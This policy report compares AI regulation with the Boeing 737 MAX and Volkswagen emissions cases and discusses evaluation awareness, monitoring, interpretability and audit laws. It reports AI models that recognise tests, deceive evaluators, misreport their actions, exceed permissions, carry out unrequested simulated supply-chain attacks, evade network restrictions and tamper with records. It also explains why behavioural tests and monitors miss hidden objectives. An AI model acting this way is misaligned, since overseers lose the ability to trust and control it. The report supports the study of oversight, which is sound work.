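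On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people, again following a bad sensor reading. The FAA's estimate had covered several decades and a much larger fleet than the few hundred aircraft then in service, but this crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC San Diego.

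The FAA had a finding and the legal power to act on it, but chose a weaker measure than grounding the plane.

### Which parts were non-compliance

Some of what Boeing did broke the rules. The approved design included an alert to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but a software error kept it from working on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and did not tell airlines or the FAA until after the first crash. The FAA's acting head later said that the alert was not necessary to meet safety regulations, but that Boeing had to install a working one because it was part of the approved design. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

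Boeing had a strong financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200, so a training requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million on that order alone. In 2013, Boeing staff had agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training.

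Other decisions were within the rules. The four-second assumption followed FAA guidance, and the international reviewers found that the FAA and Boeing had correctly applied the procedure for changed aircraft. Boeing did not have to report the ten-second test either, though the House committee called its silence "inexcusable" and a strong reason to require disclosure. It is less clear whether Boeing broke a rule by not repeating its failure analysis in 2016, because the rules left a lot of room for interpretation.

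The Transportation Department inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (February 2021) similarly found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

Democrats and Republicans in Congress agreed about the approval process more than their split over the House report suggests. Democratic staff wrote the report and Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report argued that two crashes of an aircraft that complied with the rules proved the system was "fundamentally flawed". The committee's senior Republicans had said that the FAA followed its process and relied on assumptions that it now had to re-evaluate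 (Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020)).

The MAX also shows how non-compliance risk can increase failure risk, a link the earlier formula left out by treating its factors as independent. Boeing did the assessment but was not fully open with the FAA, which made the flaw harder for the agency to spot. Full disclosure might still not have been enough, because so few FAA engineers were available to read what Boeing sent. The international reviewers thought, however, that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

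### The 2020 reform and what came after

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information, including about systems that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and it cannot delegate decisions about critical systems until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. The act also provides for boards of experts to review new designs. According to Union College, these boards check, for example, whether FAA specialists reviewed all the major issues and whether similar systems have caused problems on other aircraft.

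The same month, the Senate Commerce Committee published a staff report alleging that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times while the agency was reviewing the redesigned MCAS. If so, Boeing interfered with a new test of the assumption that had failed. In February 2021, the DOT Office of Inspector General said it was not clear that the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations.

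In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died. A better assessment of the design would not have caught this manufacturing error. A month later, a group of experts set up under the 2020 act reported that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit to protect its members better, but that managers could still retaliate against them, for instance over pay.

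### The case for delegation

Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work, because manufacturers employ many of the people who understand the designs. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the Transportation Department also called the FAA's certification system effective.

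The safety record is the strongest evidence for letting manufacturers do some of the assessment. In the five years before the 2019 review, the world had about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. U.S. airlines had one passenger death in more than ten years. A regulator that did all the work itself would need many more engineers, and would probably have to hire them from the companies it regulates.

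This record does not prove that delegation works well, because pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation also keep passengers safe. Some people inside the system were worried about delegation. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA said they felt undue pressure. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much. Delegation looks defensible when the regulator can question the maker's work, but the FAA often could not do that on the MAX.

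### What carries over to AI

AI developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, and the staffing gap is at least as wide as it was at the FAA. In some respects, AI laws already rely on the maker more than aviation law does. Under SB 53, no official approves the developer's assessment, and signatories to the European Code set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

AI products also change after the assessment, as MCAS did. A developer could test a model in April, give it longer-lasting memory in May and release it in June. A rule could require developers to repeat the relevant tests after any change that gives a model more authority, such as permission to spend money or edit a company's code, even if the model is unchanged, as the 737's sensors were. The European Code requires a new assessment when a model changes significantly, but it exempts "similarly safe or safer"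 models from outside evaluation. That exemption carries some of the same danger as aviation's rules for changed products, because each in a series of small changes can look harmless when compared with the last version.

The four-second assumption also has a close parallel in AI. OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face attack gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a real problem before they have to pause the work. A regulator could test such a time limit with unannounced drills, since people who expect an alarm respond faster, as test pilots do.

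Aviation has other advantages that AI lacks:

- **Agreed failure rates.** Engineers can estimate how often a sensor breaks by counting broken sensors. Nobody can yet say how often a model will help someone build a weapon, and the answer depends on how hard attackers try. The number in the MCAS assessment was misleading even with decades of experience behind the method.
- **Accident data.** Two crashes of a new model within five months stood out immediately against the normal rate. AI has no comparable baseline, and a developer may not know that its model contributed to a crime.
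- **Time.** Boeing applied to certify the MAX in June 2012 and received approval nearly five years later. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to announcement in six weeks.

Regulators could ground every MAX within days of the second crash. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so the developer has to find any wrong assumption in its assessment before then.

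## Volkswagen's emissions software and AI models that recognise tests

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the legally required emissions test and pollute less during it. In the laboratory the cars met the American limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), exhaust gases that harm health, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the limit. AI models can now often tell a test from real use too, although nobody programmed them to do so.

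### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

In the United States, a new car model must pass a laboratory emissions test in which the car runs on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen began in 2006 to design a diesel engine for stricter American limits. Its engineers concluded that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy, so they wrote software that recognised the published speed pattern, ran the emissions controls fully during the test, and cut them back in normal driving. American law calls such software a *defeat device* and bans it.

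In the small study that exposed the cars, engineers at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable equipment that measured the exhaust during driving (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). They used five routes in California, covering motorways, city streets and mountain roads, and took one car on a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. California's regulator also tested two of the cars on rollers in its laboratory. The report labelled the cars A, B and C, and the university's emissions research centre later identified them (CAFEE, 2019).

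| Car | NOx on the road | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except on the mountain route (about 10 times) | Not tested |

The BMW's results made it hard to attribute the other two cars' high emissions to the equipment or an impossible limit. Cold engines emit more NOx, but the engineers had warmed up all three cars before measuring. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to these three vehicles. CAFEE said the project received about $69,000 in funding and acknowledged that "serendipity played a major role".

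Regulators then questioned Volkswagen for more than 18 months. Its employees blamed technical faults, and the company installed an update, supposedly to improve durability and emissions, that made the software better at recognising tests. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* dates the agency's first formal notice to 18 September 2015. By then Volkswagen had been selling the cars for about six years. It sold about 590,000 of them in the United States and, according to the Congressional Research Service, a reported 11 million worldwide.

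Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. Earlier settlements over the same cars came to $15.7 billion, for a total of $20 billion, or about $34,000 per affected car in the United States. A grand jury also indicted six executives and employees. The civil settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had revealed its cheating.

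The European Union already knew that diesel cars emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) dates its working group on road tests to January 2011. According to DieselNet's *EU*, the first rules went to a vote in May 2015, four months before the scandal broke, but they only required manufacturers to measure and report road emissions. A second vote, in October 2015, added binding limits. From September 2017, a car's NOx emissions on the road could be no more than 2.1 times the laboratory limit, a multiplier that later fell to 1.43 and then 1.1.

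The multiplier exists partly because portable equipment is less precise than laboratory equipment (Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues, 2018, *Framework for the assessment of PEMS (Portable Emissions Measurement Systems) uncertainty*). Even so, DieselNet credits the road tests with greatly improving compliance. The road tests work because a gram of NOx per kilometre measures the same amount of pollution on a road as on laboratory rollers. AI regulators have no comparable unit for most of the dangers they worry about.

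### What researchers have measured in AI models

Researchers have measured evaluation awareness mainly by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test, or by asking a model whether a conversation came from a test.

The best-known early count, published in 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that written mentions of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% of test runs during training. The same year, Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two results came from different tests, so the higher number doesn't show that Anthropic's model was better at recognising them. Both are minimum figures, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

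The newest measurement of the second kind is *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, September 2026), co-written by staff of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The researchers collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models read the records and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether it came from an evaluation. The researchers first searched for the questions that worked best for each model.

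They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers beat its predecessors:

| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
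| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The study did not include the latest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which may score higher if the trend has continued.

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. The records of real use came from public sources and may not resemble a developer's traffic. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in scores on real conversations depended on which model had written the conversations. This was enough to change the ranking of the models being tested, so small differences between companies' scores mean little.

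A high score also does not show that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers have tested this by changing the internal activity associated with recognising a test and observing the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which this changed safety-relevant behaviour, including work that Anthropic described in its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7. For at least some models, then, a safety score depends partly on whether the model takes the situation to be real.

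A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks before its release, with OpenAI's usual safeguards off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs, without being asked to. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which faced a smaller set of tests. AISI noted that the model may have been influenced by knowing it was in a simulation, so the rate against real targets could be lower. It still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions, since in some tests the model had been explicitly told what was out of bounds.

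### What a penalty can deter

People at Volkswagen chose to deceive, knowing that the cars would fail an honest test, so prosecutors had documents, meetings and individuals to investigate. A penalty can deter such a choice if the company thinks it is likely enough to be caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheating would earn a company $3 billion and discovery would cost it $20 billion. Under the earlier rule that d × F must exceed G, the penalty would deter cheating only if the chance of discovery were above 15%. Volkswagen may have thought its chance was lower, since the official test could not expose the deception and the study that did so succeeded partly by luck.

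A model can behave differently under test without anyone at its developer intending it. Li and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 model in which reasoning about being tested emerged from training meant only to improve the model's abilities. Fines cannot deter developers from causing an effect they did not intend and may not have noticed.

The law can still regulate the choices a developer makes about its model. A developer that deliberately trained a model to look safe only in tests would be doing what Volkswagen did. A less blatant case is a developer that publishes a good test result without mentioning that it knows its model usually recognises tests. SB 53's exemption for honest and reasonable statements might protect a developer that never checked whether its model recognises tests.

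A law could close that gap by requiring developers to measure test recognition and report it beside each safety result. A fine could deter them from leaving out the figure. Li and colleagues recommend reporting it as standard practice, and their free software works with any test built on Inspect, a widely used testing framework. Regulators could use the figure to see which good results to distrust, though measuring recognition would not make the model behave consistently.

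### Can tests support what the laws ask for?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper from May 2026, go further. They reviewed 21 laws, codes and policies and concluded that several depend on claims that tests cannot support. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI rules now call for evidence of demanding claims, such as that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control, and lacks catastrophic abilities.
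2. Tests record only a model's observable behaviour.
3. A model that hides a property during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had it, so a clean record cannot show that the property is absent.
4. Evidence from inside the model could help, but independent testers rarely have the access to collect it.
5. Commercial and political pressure leads developers and governments to keep accepting the weaker evidence.

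They conclude that laws should state how much tests can establish, and that outside testers should also examine models' internal workings.

The premise about what the rules ask for is the weakest, at least for California. A company could comply with SB 53 by writing that it does not know whether its model has hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a developer can comply without proving its claims about hidden objectives, but argue that its report means little unless somebody can verify those claims. They also wrongly state that SB 53 has no civil penalties. Their premise fits the European Code better, because a signatory cannot judge the risk of losing control of a model without some view of how it behaves outside tests.

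Most tests look only at a model's outputs, but those can include its written reasoning. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators used the agents' written reasoning to work out why they had joined in. This evidence is useful but incomplete, because models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. Tests with fixed pass marks, such as China's, score only the final answers, so they provide less evidence.

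The logic of the third premise is sound, but the law rarely needs certainty. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and a test would reveal it half the time. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 5.3%. If the model usually recognises the test, so that the test would reveal the tendency only one time in ten, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.1%. A pass is therefore some evidence that the model is safe, but the strength of that evidence depends on the detection rate, which nobody knows.

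More testing helps less than it seems to when a model recognises all the tests for the same reason. Passing ten independent tests, each with a 50% chance of revealing the tendency, would cut the 10% chance that the model has it to about 1 in 9,000. If the tests succeed or fail together, passing all ten cuts the chance only to 5.3%, the same as passing one. Volkswagen's cars passed the same laboratory test year after year, and each pass added almost nothing to what regulators knew.

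The premise also matters less for misuse than for loss of control. If skilled testers cannot get a model to help with a weapon, most criminals will probably fail too, whatever the model's abilities. The risk from an unsupervised agent depends on what it does when nobody is trying to provoke it, so a model that behaves well only in tests would be most dangerous in that role.

**Who can look inside.** The fourth premise is largely right for closed models. Li and colleagues designed their benchmark to work without internal access because outsiders usually cannot get it. Seth and Sankarapu based their ratings on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025, though they note that AISI already had deeper access to some models. The European Code may also allow more access than Seth and Sankarapu assume, since outside evaluators could get internal access if the developer's own testers have it.

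The evidence that the pressure is one-way is mixed. Seth and Sankarapu note that the British and American institutes have dropped "safety" from their names and that Google DeepMind has scaled back its more ambitious research on models' internal workings. But the renamed British institute produced the Astra results, and Seth and Sankarapu also cite Anthropic's continuing work on models' internal workings. They describe the widening gap as a direction they perceive and give no data over time.

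A law should therefore not treat a passed test as proof that a model has no hidden tendencies, but this is no reason to drop the tests. Seth and Sankarapu consider them adequate for narrower questions, such as whether a model is biased in specified ways, and say they would reconsider their argument if testers routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

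Tests can lead a developer to hold back a model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

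According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain linked the problem to the model's progress in finishing difficult tasks, and OpenAI struggled to combine that persistence with staying within limits. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which it does not name, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. These accounts all draw on one Wall Street Journal report, which relied heavily on OpenAI's own description.

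In terms of the earlier formula, the tests found a danger (*s*) and the company acted on it (*a*). The danger was deception, one of the properties that Seth and Sankarapu say behavioural tests are worst at assessing. But the model deceived people in ways that the tests could detect. The case does not show how many models with better-hidden problems have passed, and such models would not make the news.

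OpenAI also made the decision itself, using a standard it had set. If that standard was the previous model's performance, it was not obviously high, because the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, attacked simulated targets in AISI's tests. A legal standard of "no worse than the last model" would be easy to apply, but it would let a new model keep any weakness the last one had.

### Monitoring after release

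A law can supplement tests with evidence from real use, as the EU did for cars. AI companies could sample real sessions, score them for the same behaviour they tested before release, and report both numbers. Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in 2% of test runs and 5% of sampled sessions, a ratio of 2.5. A law could require the developer to act when the ratio exceeds a set limit, much like the multiplier in the EU's road tests.

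Real use also produces far more data than any test. If a model completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. At 100 million sessions a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 300,000 failures a day. Only large-scale monitoring is likely to find a failure that occurs once in a million sessions.

Monitoring can also be wrong, though. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which classifiers reading a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, such a classifier would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive responses in a million, but it would also flag about 10,000 honest ones. Staff would have to examine more than 100 alerts for each deceptive response found.

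Staff can also be slow to act on an alert. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September in which an agent from another OpenAI model got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. It met the first of the 30-minute limits in its own plan and missed the second. A law that required monitoring but set no deadline for stopping a run would not have covered this delay.

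An AI developer cannot monitor people who run an open-weight model on their own computers, or see what happens after a conversation ends, such as whether someone used the answer to hurt people. Monitoring private conversations also intrudes on users who have done nothing wrong. Cars are easier to monitor because they can carry their own instruments. The European Commission has drawn up rules for on-board systems that monitor emissions and warn the driver when they are too high. According to the European Parliament, the regulation behind these rules was due to apply to new types of car from 29 November 2026.

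Developers can test a model on real conversations before releasing it. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed removing the final reply from each conversation and having the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that the results still depended partly on which model had taken part in the original conversation, even when they replaced up to nine messages. The method suits chatbots better than agents, because replaying a conversation cannot fully recreate a live computer system that the agent could change.

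### Examining a model's internal workings

Volkswagen's defeat device was software, so an investigator who understood the code could have found it without driving the car. A neural network has no such section of code. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and researchers can interpret only some of the patterns in them.

Partial methods have still produced useful results. Seth and Sankarapu describe an exercise in which teams tried to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Teams that could study the model's internals and training data did much better than the one that could not.

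They propose a voluntary trial that a law could later build on. The developer makes a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to give detailed instructions for making a biological weapon, and supports it with three kinds of evidence:

- a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts when the model should refuse
- *activation patching*, in which researchers change parts of that activity to see which ones cause the refusal
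- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to check that the mechanism arose during that training

An independent body sets the minimum scores in advance. The outside tester then repeats the analysis on secure hardware, which keeps the model's weights secret, and publishes the result even if it contradicts the developer. The three methods have different weaknesses, so a developer would find it harder to satisfy all three, accidentally or deliberately.

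At present this works only for fairly small models. Seth and Sankarapu consider parts of it feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and call the full version "aspirational" for models above 405 billion. Other researchers have found that some popular interpretation methods perform worse than simple probes or break easily. If a law rewarded particular internal patterns, developers might train models to display them, which would recreate the original problem inside the model.

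The proposal also does not close the gap that Seth and Sankarapu start from. It can support a claim that a model has a working refusal mechanism, but they exclude claims that cannot be checked against a set of examples, which probably include "This model has no hidden objectives". For now, a law could more realistically require developers to rerun their safety tests while suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and to report any change in the results. This would be roughly like testing the car off the rollers, but its effectiveness would depend on how well researchers can identify the right activity.

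### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a small group and widens access as evidence accumulates. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and the European Code lists early access for vetted users as one possible safeguard. A law could require staged release and set conditions for each step, such as a minimum number of monitored sessions and no unresolved serious incidents.

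The conditions should depend on evidence as well as time. A fixed period, like the 30 days of government access in the June order, can pass while hardly anyone uses the model. Suppose 1,000 trusted users each run 20 sessions a day for 30 days, or 600,000 sessions in total, without a serious failure. The developer can then be 95% confident that serious failures occur less than about once in 200,000 sessions. If it next opens the model to 10 million people who use it equally often, there could still be up to 1,000 serious failures a day. Several stages, each perhaps ten times larger than the last, would let the developer find common failures while fewer people are exposed.

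That calculation assumes later users resemble the first ones, and they usually won't. Vetted security staff are unlikely to ask for help with a bomb, so a first stage without incidents is weak evidence about deliberate misuse. Early users may also give a model less sensitive work than it will do later, and a company that is losing sales to competitors will push to move to the next stage quickly.

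A developer cannot release a model in stages once it has published the weights, because everyone then has the same access. A law could require developers to offer a model through their own servers before publishing its weights, while they can still monitor use and withdraw access.

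## Independent audits: checking that a developer followed the process

Most of the evidence that regulators see about frontier AI, including test results, incident reports and monitoring figures, comes from the developers. In an *independent audit*, an outside body examines whether a developer did what the law and its own framework require. Audits mainly address non-compliance risk. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test, but a company can still pass if it carefully ran tests that miss the danger.

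### What Illinois requires

Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The state Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as modelled substantially on California's and New York's. The law covers the same large developers as California's SB 53 and defines reportable incidents just as narrowly. It goes further than the other two by requiring a yearly audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

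The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but does not need a state licence. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

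The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act that covers safety frameworks, release reports, summaries of internal risk and false statements. It must also describe and explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The act does not require the auditor to test a model. The duties to report incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so a company that concealed an incident could still get a clean audit, unless the concealment also broke its own framework.

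Once the auditor delivers the report, the developer has 30 days to make a redacted version public, along with a summary, and to send that version to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may also redact the version it shows them. The report must name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe their methods. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

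A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or fails to publish a required document can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. Skipping three yearly audits could cost up to $7 million if a court counted each year as one violation. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who writes a false report.

An audit raises *d*, the chance of discovery in the earlier rule that *d* × *F* must exceed *G*. But even if discovery were certain, a $1 million fine would be less than the $77 million cost of a 14-day delay in the earlier example. Developers will probably worry more about bad publicity and about giving the attorney general evidence for a larger lawsuit under other laws.

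Illinois can also let a developer comply by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. That rule would have to require independent audits, so a federal law that only required developers to publish frameworks would not replace the Illinois audit in this way.

### California's rules for auditors

California doesn't require frontier developers to undergo audits, but Governor Newsom signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The agency must also write procedures for suspending them, for example over misleading reports, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analysing an earlier version of the bill, described these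 organisations as "effectively super-auditors" that could judge whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance.

No company has to hire an auditor, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. The law offers a modest incentive to hire one. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit that followed a standard the state has identified counts as relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case.

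The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the register must open by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would also have banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards.

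California's criteria are due on the day the audit duty in Illinois's law begins, and California's register may open a year later. The first Illinois auditors could therefore start work before any state has approved them.

### The company writes the records

An auditor usually checks a developer's process after the fact, using the company's own documents. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each model for biological weapons risks before release. The auditor asks for proof and is given a results file dated 3 March, a week before the launch. A company that ran the test in April, or never ran it, could produce the same file.

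*Tamper-evident logs* would make it harder for a developer to alter its records. Each new entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an old entry changes every later code. If the developer sends the latest code to an outside body every day, it cannot later change the entries before it without being caught. The logs would also help if a model interfered with the records, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to do.

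Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to catch fraudulent security certificates. Neither California nor Illinois requires such logs for safety records, though. A log also proves only that the company recorded something on a certain date, so a false entry made on the right day would look genuine.

### Hidden training runs

An auditor can examine only the models it knows about. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from a research model that OpenAI never released, and outsiders might not have heard of the model without the attack. From outside a data centre, a training run looks much like any other heavy use of the chips.

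Illinois requires each large developer to file a yearly disclosure statement starting in 2027. The National Law Review (2026) reports a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file. Under the act, the statement must identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, but not its models or training runs. The state agency might be able to require those too, because it decides what else the statement must contain.

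Auditors could also compare the computation a developer owns or rents with the work it declares. If each chip performs a thousand trillion useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours. A developer with 100,000 chips has about 876 million chip-hours a year. If its declared work accounted for 90% of them, the remaining 88 million would be enough for three such runs.

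Companies already keep records of chip use for scheduling and billing, and accountants routinely check stock against records. Confirming what the chips were doing is harder, because a developer could record a training run as ordinary customer use. Researchers have proposed ways to check this from the chips themselves, but the methods are still experimental.

### Employees who report violations

A large training run needs many staff, so an employee may be the person most likely to reveal a hidden one. The Illinois General Assembly protects the same narrow group of safety staff as SB 53 when they report a danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses.

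An engineer who maintains the chips and notices an undeclared run would probably not belong to that group. That engineer would rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the same law amended to protect people who report violations in good faith. The new law itself lists no fine for retaliation. In California, AB 1405 extends protection to the auditors' employees, who might know that their firm had softened a report.

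This is the most established remedy in law, but it works only if someone is willing to speak up. The Boeing employees who knew about the test pilot's slow reaction to MCAS kept quiet.

### Judging whether a company followed its framework

An auditor of GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to choose between OpenAI's reading of its framework and the Midas Project's. Illinois's standard of substantial compliance adds another judgement. Suppose a developer keeps 39 of the 40 commitments in its framework, but releases a model without the promised outside test of its safeguards against biological misuse. One auditor might report substantial compliance with a single deviation, while another might say the developer had failed to comply.

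The proposed remedy is to agree on criteria before the audit, such as which commitments are essential and what evidence proves that a company kept them. SB 813 directs the state to set up working groups to do this, with safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This work is at an early stage, and frontier AI safety has nothing comparable to the financial audit standards that accountants have developed over decades. In the meantime, Illinois requires a description of each material deviation, which lets readers form their own view as long as the developer does not redact too much.

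### Secrecy and security

Developers have good reasons to restrict auditors' access to documents, since stolen test results could help an attacker. The Illinois act lets developers require auditors to read documents on the premises and forbid them from taking notes or making copies.

Suppose a developer's tests produced 50,000 transcripts in a year. One auditor who spent five minutes on each would need more than two years to read them all. An auditor with suitable software could search them in a day, but only if the developer gave the software access to them. The agreed scope can also limit what outsiders examine. When METR's staff helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, their agreement with OpenAI excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

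Developers could instead give auditors deeper access under tight control, in a secure room where the auditors can run their own software and tests on the company's computers. Government testers already have some such access, but independent testers rarely do. The Illinois act entitles auditors to all "materials" they reasonably need, but it is unclear whether that includes the model itself.

### A shortage of qualified people

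Many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit their developers have worked for those developers, and some still own shares in them. Illinois bans financial interests between a developer and its audit firm, but for individual members of the audit team it only requires the report to disclose conflicts. A former Anthropic engineer with Anthropic shares might be able to help audit the company, or its main competitor, as long as the report disclosed the conflict.

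Lawmakers can set standards for auditors, as SB 813 and AB 1405 do, but they cannot quickly increase the number of experts. An early version of SB 53 would have delayed audits until 2030 for this reason. Public funding for training and government testing teams would help, but it could take years, and developers can usually offer the same people much higher salaries.

### One audit a year, many releases

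From April to the start of September 2026, Anthropic announced or released at least five models: Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. An auditor reviewing that period the following spring might find a breach in the assessment of a model the company had already replaced.

Unannounced inspections would shorten the delay. An inspector could arrive on any day and ask for the evidence behind the latest release. Suppose a developer makes ten releases in a year and skips the full assessment for two of them. An inspector who examines three releases at random has a 53% chance of finding at least one of them. The developer would also not know in advance which releases the inspector would examine.

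Environmental and nuclear regulators have long used inspections, but neither the Illinois act nor SB 53 provides for them.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators, who would work inside the companies instead of visiting once a year. The evaluators could see a model before its release and notice that staff had skipped a test while there was still time to run it. This would address both the limits on access and the long gaps between audits.

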